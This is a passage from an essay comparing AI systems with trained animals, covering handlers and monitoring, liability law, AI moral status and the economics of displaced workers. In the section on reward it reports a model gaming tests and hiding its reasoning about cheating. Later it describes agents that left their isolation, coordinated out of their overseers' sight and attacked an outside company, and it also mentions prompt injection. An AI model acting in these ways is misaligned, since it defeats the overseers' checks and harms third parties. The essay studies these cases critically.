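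Familiarity takes work. A person can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey, and Wood thinks the same is true of an AI system. The handler should be present while engineers train it, learn what data they use, see the mistakes it makes and try to fool or break it. In the field, the handler decides whether it is safe and lawful to release the system, and must refuse if it would put too many civilians at risk, even when an officer has ordered its use. Afterwards, the handler helps the technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. The handler also answers for the harm the system does, although how the law should divide that responsibility is a separate question.

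Wood accepts that machines differ from dogs in important ways. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems fail because of programming errors, bad or poisoned data, or enemy jamming. A dog's mistake is usually limited to one situation, but an AI system's mistake may reflect a fault throughout the system. A network can also spread a single failure across many weapons at once, so he wants humans to control AI systems much more closely than they would need to control a dog.

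Another difficulty is that handlers can become attached to their machines. A bomb-disposal soldier once ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, though robots are sent to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests keeping the software separate from the vehicle it controls, so that a handler who loses the vehicle still has the software he trained with.

The handler's gut feeling is the weakest part of Wood's case. Pilots and tank commanders sometimes sense that a machine is not right before they can say why, but that feeling is useful only if it is right often enough. Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity doesn't translate directly into prediction, and that a dog's owner needs some technical knowledge too. He also leaves open whether comparing AI with a familiar pet would lead people to trust it too much. These questions need experiments, and so far the handler model rests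 mostly on argument.

### From breeding to reward

Engineers and animal trainers do similar things in a similar order. Over many generations, people choose which sheepdogs will have puppies and produce a breed inclined to circle sheep without killing them. A trainer then teaches an individual dog to do this on command.

A language model's abilities begin with pretraining. Engineers start with a network of billions of numbers, mostly set at random, and use it to predict the next word in a passage of text. Software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely next time. After an enormous number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. It then has abilities and tendencies but no particular job, like a young sheepdog.

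Breeders can only select among the animals that are born, and evolution had shaped the dog's ancestors long before anyone bred them. Pretraining, by contrast, changes a single network directly and takes months at most. A dog inherits appetites and fears that helped its ancestors survive, while a model picks up patterns from human writing, including the lies and schemes that people have described.

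A trainer rewards a dog with food as soon as it does the right thing. Riders mostly use pressure, according to Flemisch and colleagues, and stop pressing with the leg the moment the horse responds. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a person or a program scores them. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. A model can make thousands of attempts at the same problem without tiring, so training goes much faster than with an animal.

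A dog wants food before training begins, but a model has no such need for a high score, which is the number that determines how the training software changes it. This makes it harder to say what the model has come to "want", if the word applies at all. Still, trainers of both dogs and models can reward only what they can observe or measure, which may not be what they meant to teach.

Training also has to prepare a learner for surprises. In a method called "sacking", horse trainers gradually expose a young horse to unusual sights, such as a sack, until it stops being frightened by them. Jarrahi and Ahalt point to adversarial training, in which engineers give a model misleading inputs to make it more robust. In both cases, trainers can prepare the learner only for the kinds of surprises they have thought of.

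### When reward teaches something else

In the early 1900s a German horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. A panel of 13 experts led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. Another psychologist, Oskar Pfungst, then tested the horse and published his study in English as *Clever Hans* (1911).

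Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* reports that Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and the horse could see him, but only 6% when von Osten did not know it. Hans was responding to tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number of taps. Von Osten had honestly tried to reward arithmetic, but watching the questioner earned the same reward, so Hans learned to do that instead.

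The psychologists Keller and Marian Breland ran a business in Arkansas that trained animals for zoos, shops and television, and by 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they describe a different problem, which they call a persistent pattern of failures.

Pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" in return for food did it quickly at first. Over the following weeks they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made this worse. A raccoon that could put one coin in a box would not let go of two, and spent minutes rubbing them together.

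These animals were treating the coins like food, which pigs root for and raccoons rub and wash. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift" and concluded that nobody could predict or control an animal's behaviour without knowing its instincts and evolutionary history. Unlike Hans, who had found an easier way to earn his reward, the pigs lost theirs by rooting at the coins.

Some of the trouble appeared only when the setting changed. The Brelands trained chickens, each in a cage beside a toy baseball field, to pull a loop that swung a bat. When they removed the cage to take photographs, the chickens ran onto the field and chased the ball everywhere, although no one had rewarded them for that. Testing the chickens only in their cages would not have revealed this tendency, which supports Wood's advice that handlers should try hard to make a system fail before they rely on it.

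In March 2025, OpenAI described a clear AI parallel to Hans. The company was rewarding a model for writing programs that passed automatic tests. In one training run, the model learned to make a program stop early, so that some of the tests never ran and the model received credit anyway. As with Hans, the reward went to something that usually accompanied the skill, and the learner found a way to produce it without the skill.

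OpenAI had an advantage over Pfungst, because the model wrote out its reasoning before it acted. A second model read that reasoning and flagged the cheating. But when researchers penalised the model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. Reading an AI system's reasoning gives a handler information that a dog handler cannot get, unless training has taught the system to leave out the important part.

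### What a dog handler can take for granted

A dog handler relies on the dog staying much the same from day to day. He may work with it for years, and the "feel" that Wood values builds up over that time. AI companies replace their models far more often. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than three months after the original, and a company can also alter a model without changing its name. A user who has learned where one version fails may have to start again after an update, and may not know that the model has changed.

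An army or a hospital could solve this by keeping a tested version of the AI system and refusing updates, but it would then miss improvements, including fixes for known faults. Dog handlers rarely have to choose between a dog they know and one with fewer faults.

Copying also makes one handler's experience more useful to others. Two dogs from the same litter can behave quite differently, so knowing one is an imperfect guide to the other. Copies of the same model share nearly everything, so a weakness that one careful handler discovers will usually be present in all of them. A few experts could therefore find weaknesses on behalf of millions of users, while each dog handler has to find their own dog's weaknesses alone.

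But if nobody discovers the weakness in time, all the copies would fail in the same situation, a correlated failure like the horse influenza of 1872. Identical software is even more uniform than a city's horses, and every copy would have the fault from the start, whereas the influenza took days to spread between stables.

Language gives people much better control over an AI system than they have over a dog. They can explain a task, add exceptions and ask what happened, while a dog learns a limited set of commands. But language also exposes the system to false or hostile messages. A stranger can't persuade a guard dog with an argument, but an AI agent that reads a web page may follow instructions that someone has planted there. Unlike a dog, a model can also give a fluent account of work it never did.

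People have also lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what a dog can never do. A handler can leave one in an office without worrying that it will read the files or copy the keys. People have no such experience with AI systems, and tests of what a system can do may have too few tasks hard enough to find its limits, as METR's did with Claude Mythos Preview. A safety plan that depends on a system being unable to do something therefore needs recent evidence that it still can't.

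### When helpers turn on their own side

The animal in the analogy can be more dangerous than a dog, and Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) use the war elephant in their paper *War Elephants*. Feldman and Dant work for a defence contractor, and Dreany for the United States Marine Corps' Warfighting Lab. They take their history from one modern book, John Kistler's *War Elephants*, so the details of any single episode need some caution. But commanders certainly feared their own elephants as well as the enemy's.

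When Antigonus Gonatas besieged the Greek city of Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them on fire and drove them at his elephants. The elephants panicked and fled, which broke the siege. Antigonus afterwards had pigs live among his elephants so that the elephants would get used to them, much as trainers sack out a horse by repeatedly exposing it to things that frighten it.

In 1023, while Mahmud of Ghazni was campaigning in India, saboteurs drugged his elephants' drinking water, and the elephants ran wild in his camp. Mahmud ordered his men to kill them, but their drivers, called mahouts, regained enough control to lead them into the forest until the drugs wore off. More obedient elephants would not have solved either army's problem, because one enemy exploited something the animals had never encountered and the other tampered with the animals themselves.

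Feldman and colleagues want combat AI to have its own mahouts, or elephant drivers. These operators would not fight, and would only monitor the AI systems and switch off any that went wrong. They could also choose among several models. If every weapon runs the same model, an enemy needs to find only one weakness to disable them all. If a weakness turned the weapons on their own side, the army would have to withdraw every weapon of that type for inspection.

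Between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems, some of them broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

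METR published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. Hans also paid attention to the person who judged his answers, but unlike the agents, he did not go outside the place where he was being tested.

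The elephants are a poor guide to this incident in one important way. Frightened or drugged elephants are dangerous because they stop working together and stop obeying anyone, whereas the agents cooperated and continued to pursue a goal. A handler who watches for signs of panic or confusion could easily miss several hundred agents doing the wrong thing together in an orderly way.

One handler also could not have kept up with this much activity. A person who spent ten seconds on each message and file would need more than eight days without sleep to read them all, and the attack lasted about three. Giving each agent its own handler would take 1,200 people, most of whom would see only part of what the group was planning. Flemisch and colleagues described a loosely similar problem in 2003. They thought that vehicles might one day travel in herds, and warned that simple rules followed by each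 vehicle could produce complicated behaviour in the group, even a "destructive stampede".

A defender of the handler view can reply that nobody was handling these agents in Wood's sense. If 700 dogs escape from a kennel and attack a neighbour, the sensible conclusion is that the kennel had too many dogs, too few staff and a bad fence. Handlers have always used leads, muzzles and locked gates as well as their feel for the animal, and they don't release a dog they can't call back. On this reply, the incident shows what happens when a company ignores the handler's rules, the first of which would be to run no more agents than people can supervise.

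I think this reply is right, but it treats the handler model as a requirement for companies rather than a description of what they do. Meeting that requirement would also sacrifice much of the appeal of agents, which is that one person can set hundreds of them to work. Feldman and colleagues try to reduce the human workload by having software share the monitoring. If many copies began to behave oddly at once, they would all withdraw automatically, and an "AI operator proxy" trained alongside the human operators would take over when communications failed.

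An automatic stop of this kind might have limited the damage at Hugging Face if it had detected the messages. The proxy is harder to defend because the handler is then another AI system, which someone must also get to know. If it comes from the same model as the agents it monitors, it may share their faults. A doctor or soldier who works with one system, knows it well and controls when it changes can meet Wood's conditions, but a company with a thousand agents can meet them only by running far fewer or by trusting software to do most of the handling.

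## Should law and ethics treat AI systems as they treat animals?

A company that runs more AI agents than anyone can monitor has to expect some of them to cause damage that nobody told them to cause. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem with animals, which also act on their own and can't pay for the damage they do.

Common law, the rules that judges in England and later America built up case by case, treats wild and domestic animals differently. A person who keeps a tiger or an elephant is strictly liable for the harm it does, which means they must pay even if they took every sensible precaution. In 1957 an English court applied this rule to a circus whose elephant, frightened by a small dog, had knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because the law classes all elephants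 as dangerous.

Under the common law, the keeper of a dog, horse or cow is strictly liable for harm it causes only if he knew that this animal had a dangerous tendency. Otherwise, the victim has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. People sometimes call this the "one free bite" rule, although an owner who has seen his dog lunge at visitors can be strictly liable for its first bite. Many American states have since made owners strictly liable for dog bites, and in England the Animals Act 1971 replaced the common-law rules with broadly similar ones.

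In 2009 Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous robot should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. They argued that a robot's unpredictability shouldn't excuse its owner, since courts don't excuse a horse's trainer even though the best trainer can't control a horse at every moment. In a 2010 paper, Kelley and his colleagues separated dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested that governments might ban or restrict the dangerous ones, as some do with dangerous dogs.

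The idea has come back with AI agents. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone controls and answers for them. An Air Canada chatbot that offered a customer a discount the airline didn't want to honour is a Pomeranian, because it did little harm and had an obvious owner. An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, and whose ownership nobody can prove, is a wolf.

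Weinstock also says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. This is a problem for any rule that classifies by kind, because an elephant is large wherever it goes, while the danger of an AI model depends partly on what it can access. The same model can be harmless in a chat window and cause severe financial harm once someone gives it the password to a bank account.

### Who pays for the deleted records?

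Suppose a bookkeeping firm rents an AI agent to match its clients' invoices with their suppliers' order records. One supplier, a timber merchant, gives the agent access to its database. The agent mistakes several thousand entries for duplicates and deletes them, and the merchant spends £30,000 rebuilding its records.

Under the wild-animal rule, the bookkeeping firm pays as the agent's keeper, however carefully it set the agent up. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a similar law, modelled on the Animals Act, with the user as keeper. But the proposal mixes two rules. It makes the user liable only if he knew the agent was dangerous, whereas the Act requires such knowledge only for animals that don't belong to a dangerous species.

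Under the known-tendency rule, the firm pays if it knew that this agent tended to delete things. Otherwise, the merchant bears the loss unless it can prove that the firm was careless. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* concedes, an agent may have no history of misbehaviour, and if its failures are rare and random, a user cannot learn of them in time.

But copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and the agent's developer receives complaints from all its customers, so it will usually know of a tendency long before a bookkeeper using the agent does. The rule would therefore work much better against the developer than against the user, although the developer is not the agent's keeper in the ordinary sense.

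Under product liability, the developer pays if the merchant can show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. The claim does not depend on what the bookkeeping firm knew. The merchant may still go uncompensated, because product liability law often excludes business losses, as the new European rules do.

All three results assume that a court would count lost data as damage. Judges developed the animal rules for bites and trampled crops, so a court might refuse.

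The choice of rule matters most to the bookkeeping firm, which could lose £30,000 through a mistake it could neither foresee nor understand. Pearson (2026) argues for shielding end users from negligence claims, on the grounds that AI models are too complex and change too quickly for users to predict. This is nearly the opposite of treating the user like an animal's keeper. The shield seems too generous to a firm that gave an agent permission to delete records when the agent only needed to read them.

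### The objection from the makers

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), the ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio say they think the comparison is fundamentally flawed. They accept that robots resemble animals in several ways. Both differ from humans, can be trained, and can help or hurt people, who grow attached to them. But they argue that an animal is a living organism that perceives and feels, while a robot is a machine. In its summary of the paper, the University of Bergen describes the difference as animals' ability to suffer, which robots lack.

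Johnson and Verdicchio argue that thinking about dogs leads a court to look for a robot's owner, and that it may then overlook the manufacturer, who had far more influence over what the machine does. An owner influences an animal by training something that nature supplied, whereas people create a robot entirely. Johnson and Verdicchio say that a robot's makers completely understand its circuits and wrote its instructions. Even a robot that learns depends on people to design and train it. They agree that strict liability and negligence are relevant, but only because robots are "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability".

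Some people argue for protecting robots because those who abuse them may become crueller to other people, as some claim about those who abuse animals. Johnson and Verdicchio doubt the evidence for this, since farmers and slaughterhouse workers don't generally become cruel to other people. They add that if abusing robots did have this effect, designers could make robots that look less human and show no signs of pain, which is not an option with animals.

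In *Are robots like animals?*, Danaher (2019) defends the analogy. Danaher's simplest point is that it rebuts the claim that manufacturers should escape liability because their robots acted autonomously. Horses act autonomously too, and their owners still pay for the damage. This is correct, and probably the best use of the analogy, but it doesn't settle whether a robot's owner or its manufacturer should pay.

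He also rejects the contrast between natural animals and artificial robots. People have bred domestic animals for many generations, and an engineer, like a dog trainer, works mostly with materials and methods that others have handed down. These similarities weaken the contrast but don't remove it, because an AI company still has far more control than a breeder. It can test thousands of copies of a model and withdraw all of them in the same afternoon.

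Danaher is much more convincing when he argues that makers don't fully understand what they make. Teams build robots from parts that other teams designed, and some of the software is opaque to everyone. Language models have strengthened his point, because their answers depend on numbers set in training that even their developers can only partly interpret.

Danaher adds that knowing how something works doesn't make a person responsible for it. Biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and nobody blames them for what the worm does. But they didn't make or sell the worm. A drug company may not know why its pill harms some patients, and it can still be liable because it chose to sell the pill and was best placed to test it. So although Danaher shows that Johnson and Verdicchio overstate what makers know, their main conclusion, that courts should look to the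 makers, still holds.

Danaher's last argument is about control. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending radio signals to electrodes he had put in its brain. Owners could in principle fit dogs with something similar, and Danaher thinks we don't demand this mainly because it would be cruel. How much control the law can require over an animal or machine therefore depends partly on what we owe it. Johnson and Verdicchio's only answer to this is their conviction that robots can't suffer.

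### Agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes legal standards for AI without comparing it to animals. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. If an AI program has no intentions, a company could escape those rules by having a program do what an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin want courts to use objective standards instead. A court could presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care.

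"Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. An employer usually pays for harm that an employee carelessly does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Ayres and Balkin think people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a clerk at the bookkeeping firm carelessly deleted the merchant's records, the firm would have to pay, so it should also pay when its software does the same. The developer could also be liable for a design that created more risk than its benefits justified.

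This fits AI better than either animal rule because it covers everyone who had some control, including a company that only hosts the program. The word "reasonable" is hard to apply, though, because courts have a fair idea of how carefully a clerk should work but much less experience of how often a well-designed AI agent deletes the wrong file.

*Acting with AI* (2026) partly answers this question by looking at how the person and the system worked together. Product liability applies easily when the system is only a tool. But when a person and an AI system plan a long task together, a court may have to divide the blame according to what the person could realistically have checked.

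Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object less to Ayres and Balkin's remedy than to their description of AI systems as lacking intentions. They cite experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and developed strategies, and suggest factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. Like Ayres and Balkin, they don't think this requires making AI systems legal persons. In practice the two proposals would often lead to the same result, since Ayres and Balkin would already let courts presume an intention where none exists.

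Weinstock is more open to legal personhood, because he worries about agents with no traceable owner. An agent might set others to work through so many layers that nobody could connect the last one to a person, or it might keep running after its user had forgotten it. If the agent could be sued like a corporation, a victim would at least have a defendant. But suing an agent with no money would achieve little, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that punishing one copy would achieve nothing if the user could open another. Weinstock's more modest proposal is to give agents the equivalent of a dog collar. Banks would refuse access to any agent that didn't identify its owner, which would help before any damage was done as well as afterwards.

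### The law in late 2026

Recent laws on AI harm have built on product liability and negligence rather than on the rules for animals. The largest change is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

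The text from the Council of the European Union (2024) treats software as a product, so the developer of a defective AI system can be strictly liable. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, they need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. Courts can also order the developer to disclose evidence, and the developer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

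However, only natural persons can claim, and the directive covers lost data only if it was not used for professional purposes. A private person could therefore claim if the same agent had wiped their family archive, but the timber merchant would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This resembles the dog owner's defence that he didn't know his dog would bite, but it is harder to prove, because the company's own ignorance is not enough. Countries may opt out of this defence, and Finland will continue to do so.

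All 27 member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from around August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported in August that, with federal legislation moving slowly, victims mostly had to sue under existing laws. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says courts remain unsure whether an AI model is a product and offers states a model bill to settle the question.

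A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the law doesn't create strict liability. Under this law, the bookkeeping firm could not argue that its agent had acted autonomously, but the merchant would still need another ground for its claim.

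### Appeal and the capacity to suffer

The law also protects animals from people. A farmer can sell a cow but can't torture it, so something can be property and still have legal protection. AI systems could get similar protection without becoming legal persons, but they would need a claim to moral status, which means being owed consideration for their own sake and not only for their usefulness to others.

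Darling compares robots with working partners such as oxen. In Kozlov's interview *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, she says that people like to think they care about an animal's capacity to suffer, but their laws and behaviour show otherwise. They may care more about a fluffy robot seal than about a living slug. People have treated most animals as tools or products and a few as companions, and she expects them to do the same with robots, though she adds that she isn't recommending it.

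American law partly supports her view. The federal Animal Welfare Act covers hamsters and guinea pigs in laboratories but excludes rats and mice bred for research. There is no good reason to think hamsters suffer more than rats. Appeal explains only part of the difference, because laboratories also use far more mice and rats, and protecting them would cost much more.

Other cases count against her view. In 2022 Britain recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, meaning able to have feelings such as pain, after a scientific review for the government found strong evidence that they are. Evidence can therefore lead governments to protect animals that few people find adorable, provided that scientists know what evidence to look for.

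There are reasonable grounds for thinking that mammals and birds feel pain. They have nerves that respond to injury and brains related to ours by descent. Their behaviour also suggests pain. Lame chickens eat more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens do, which is hard to explain unless the drug relieves something unpleasant. The chickens can't have learned this behaviour from written accounts of human pain.

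A language model is trained to continue human text, including an enormous amount written by people in pain, so one would expect it to sometimes write that it is afraid or lonely whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem, in which a system can reproduce the signs that people use to detect feelings because those signs were in its training data. A model's denials of feeling are equally poor evidence, since its developer may have trained it to make them. Pfungst could test the horse Clever Hans by hiding the questioner, but nobody can easily remove expressions of human feeling from the text that a model learns from.

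This is a serious problem for Danaher, who thinks behaviour is the best evidence of sentience because we can't observe feelings directly, even in other people. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves as though it suffers, we should treat it as having moral status. His argument works against Johnson and Verdicchio, who give little reason for their claim that no robot will ever suffer. But behaviour is good evidence of feeling only when feeling is its most likely cause. Feeling is the most likely cause of a dog's yelp, but a language model's behaviour has another explanation that we already know to be true.

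*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 paper by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, offers a better argument for Johnson and Verdicchio's side. Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive, because brains evolved to keep a body within the narrow limits it needs to survive. A computer program has no body to regulate. On this view, making language models more intelligent would not bring them closer to feeling anything. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but he doesn't rule it out.

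*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and their colleagues, argues that conscious AI is a realistic possibility in the near future. It doesn't claim that any current system is conscious. Because conversation is weak evidence of consciousness, the report recommends that researchers look inside the systems for features that leading theories connect with it. It also asks AI companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their models and prepare policies before they need them.

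These positions are closer than they look, since neither relies on what a chatbot says about itself and both leave room for doubt. They differ on whether the right kind of computation would be enough for a system to feel, and nobody has an experiment that could settle this. Until someone does, a company can take inexpensive precautions, such as studying the question and keeping records of its models, but it would be hard to justify giving up safety measures for a system that probably feels nothing.

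If Darling is right about human nature, people's sympathy will go to the wrong systems. A companion app with a warm voice will attract far more sympathy than an agent that sorts invoices overnight, even if both run on the same model. The company behind the app also profits from that attachment, and Darling worries more about companies exploiting people this way than about the robots themselves.

Danaher's point about the bull would then become practical. A company can now stop, copy or retrain an agent without wondering whether it has wronged the agent, so the law can demand much tighter control over AI than over a dog. Good evidence that agents could suffer would make that control harder to justify, but the people the agents might harm would need it just as much.

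## Could human workers lose their place as horses did?

In the comparisons with trained animals, AI is the animal, and people manage it or are responsible for it. The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, instead compared people to the animals. From the late 1970s, he warned that computers could replace workers as tractors had replaced horses.

Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, points out that productivity, usually measured as output per worker, can rise because workers are being replaced. If statisticians divided the harvest by the number of horses on farms, the horse's "productivity" would rise throughout the years when tractors were replacing it, because there were fewer horses to divide by. The same thing happened with telephone operators. Handling a million long-distance calls took several thousand of them around 1950 and a few dozen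 by 1979. So if a company reports that each worker produces twice as much with AI, that doesn't show whether it will want more workers or fewer.

He set out the analogy more fully in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that engines had replaced muscle, but people still had to guide the engines, so their minds became more valuable and wages rose. Computers were now replacing mental work too, and in principle a machine could replace anyone who works by following specific instructions. Leontief denied that displaced workers would necessarily find other jobs, since the horses that lost their work in transport and farming had not found any. Creative imagination seemed to him the only human ability that machines could not replace.

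He also considered whether workers could keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, though wages have a lower limit. Similarly, a farmer could put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses less, but only for a while, because tractors kept improving and horses have to eat.

Leontief thought the important difference between workers and horses was that workers can vote. If horses could have voted, he joked, Congress might have put 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He expected workers to use their votes to demand shorter working hours and payments to make up for lost wages.

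Leontief's forecast of unemployment was wrong. In a 1982 essay for *Scientific American*, he described American unemployment as rising from one business cycle to the next. The rate was above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983. But as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out, it later fell to 5.5% or lower in several periods. Leontief had written very little about the new industries that technology creates. He was more accurate about inequality, which grew, while opportunities for less skilled workers shrank.

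The history of the horse suggests a reason for his mistake. The computers of the 1980s were more like the locomotive, which left work for horses, than the motor lorry, which replaced them. Those computers did some tasks very well but left people plenty to do around them. His failed forecast is therefore weak evidence about a machine that could do the surrounding work as well.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

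Many economists answer Leontief with the principle of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other output to do the task than another producer would, even if the other producer is better at everything. People will therefore always have a comparative advantage in something, but horses had one too and still lost their place.

Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day, where a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile. A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles, so it is better at both jobs. But each acre ploughed means 10 fewer ton-miles hauled by the tractor and only 5 fewer by the horse, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

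A farmer has a horse and a tractor, must plough 3 acres a day, and earns money by hauling for other people in the remaining time. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has two-fifths of the day left and hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles of hauling a day, and is worth keeping only if that extra hauling earns more than the horse's upkeep costs.

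The table adds some invented prices. The horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, $1.00 for feed and 50 cents for everything else. The last column shows what happens if the price of feed halves.

| Price of haulage per ton-mile | Value of the horse's work per day | Gain or loss from keeping it | Gain or loss if feed costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $2.00 | gain of 50 cents | gain of $1.00 |
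| 15 cents | $1.50 | nothing | gain of 50 cents |
| 10 cents | $1.00 | loss of 50 cents | nothing |
| 8 cents | 80 cents | loss of 70 cents | loss of 20 cents |

The farmer breaks even on the horse at 15 cents. Below that, the farmer saves money by getting rid of it, even though it is as strong as ever and still has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do if the farmer keeps it, but doesn't guarantee that the work will cover the cost of keeping it.

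Cheaper feed helped for a time. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. In the example, halving the price of feed lowers the tipping point from 15 cents to 10. But even if feed were free, the stable, the farrier, the vet and the farmer's time would still cost 50 cents a day, so the horse would not be worth keeping once the price of haulage fell below 5 cents.

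AI could also make much of what people buy cheaper. A worker whose pay falls by half is no worse off if the cost of living also falls by half. The danger is that the price of what people can produce might fall faster than the price of what they need, especially if they need something AI doesn't make cheaper, such as a home in a crowded city.

### How much could a worker earn beside a machine that can do everything?

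We can also work out the horse's value from the tractor time it saves. By ploughing one acre, the horse saves the tractor a fifth of a day. When haulage costs 20 cents, a full day of the tractor's time is worth $10, so the horse's work is worth $2, and no farmer would pay more than that for it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to people. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He imagines an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power. The supply of computing power keeps growing but is never unlimited. In the long run, the highest wage a worker can earn is

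wage = A × CEU

CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing power AI needs to match what the worker produces in a given time, such as an hour, measured on whichever of the worker's tasks needs the most computing power. A is the value of the extra output that one more unit of computing power would produce. In a competitive market, A is also the price of that unit.

Suppose AI needs five hours on a chip to do what a bookkeeper does in one hour, and an hour on a chip costs $4. The bookkeeper can earn at most $20 an hour, because above that an employer would rent chips instead. If AI and people are both doing this work, her wage won't stay below $20 for long either, because each hour she works frees $20 worth of computing and employers will compete to hire her.

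If new software could do the same bookkeeping in one chip-hour, and chips still cost $4, the limit would fall to $4. But if the software became five times better at every job, each chip-hour would be worth five times as much, so the limit would stay at $20. The bookkeeper is therefore in most danger if AI improves at her tasks faster than at others. Similarly, a tractor that ploughed twice as fast but hauled no better would have cut the horse's value from 10 ton-miles to 5, while one twice as good at both would have left it at 10.

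Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without it, which is probably true of energy production and science. He calls other work supplementary, probably including hospitality and crafts. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. Some supplementary work stays entirely human, but only because it pays too little to justify the computing power AI would need to do it.

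Wages stop growing with the economy once AI can do everything. Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains the change by asking whether workers would be missed if they stayed at home. The value of their labour grows as fast as output while they do bottleneck work, but after that it stays constant however rich the economy becomes.

Workers' share of income therefore falls towards zero, even if no one takes a pay cut. If human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing power and computers supply another 100, workers can receive up to half of all income. If computers later supply 9,900 units, workers can receive at most 1%.

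Restrepo is much more optimistic about wages themselves. He argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could otherwise move to a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and earn their old wages.

This argument would have failed for horses. Even in a valley without tractors, they would have needed cropland for their feed, and the valley's owner could have earned more by using that land to grow food for people. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources, because a zone without AI would have to compete for them. He expects AI to help supply more land and energy. The speed at which it does so matters a great deal, because people need both and data centres use large amounts of electricity.

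His result is also about total wages, so some workers could still lose out. If computing power is the main constraint, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. But if computing power is plentiful and better algorithms are the constraint, a skill can lose its value suddenly. Workers may earn very high pay for the last task that AI can't do, then lose that premium once AI can do it too.

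### Tools and new jobs

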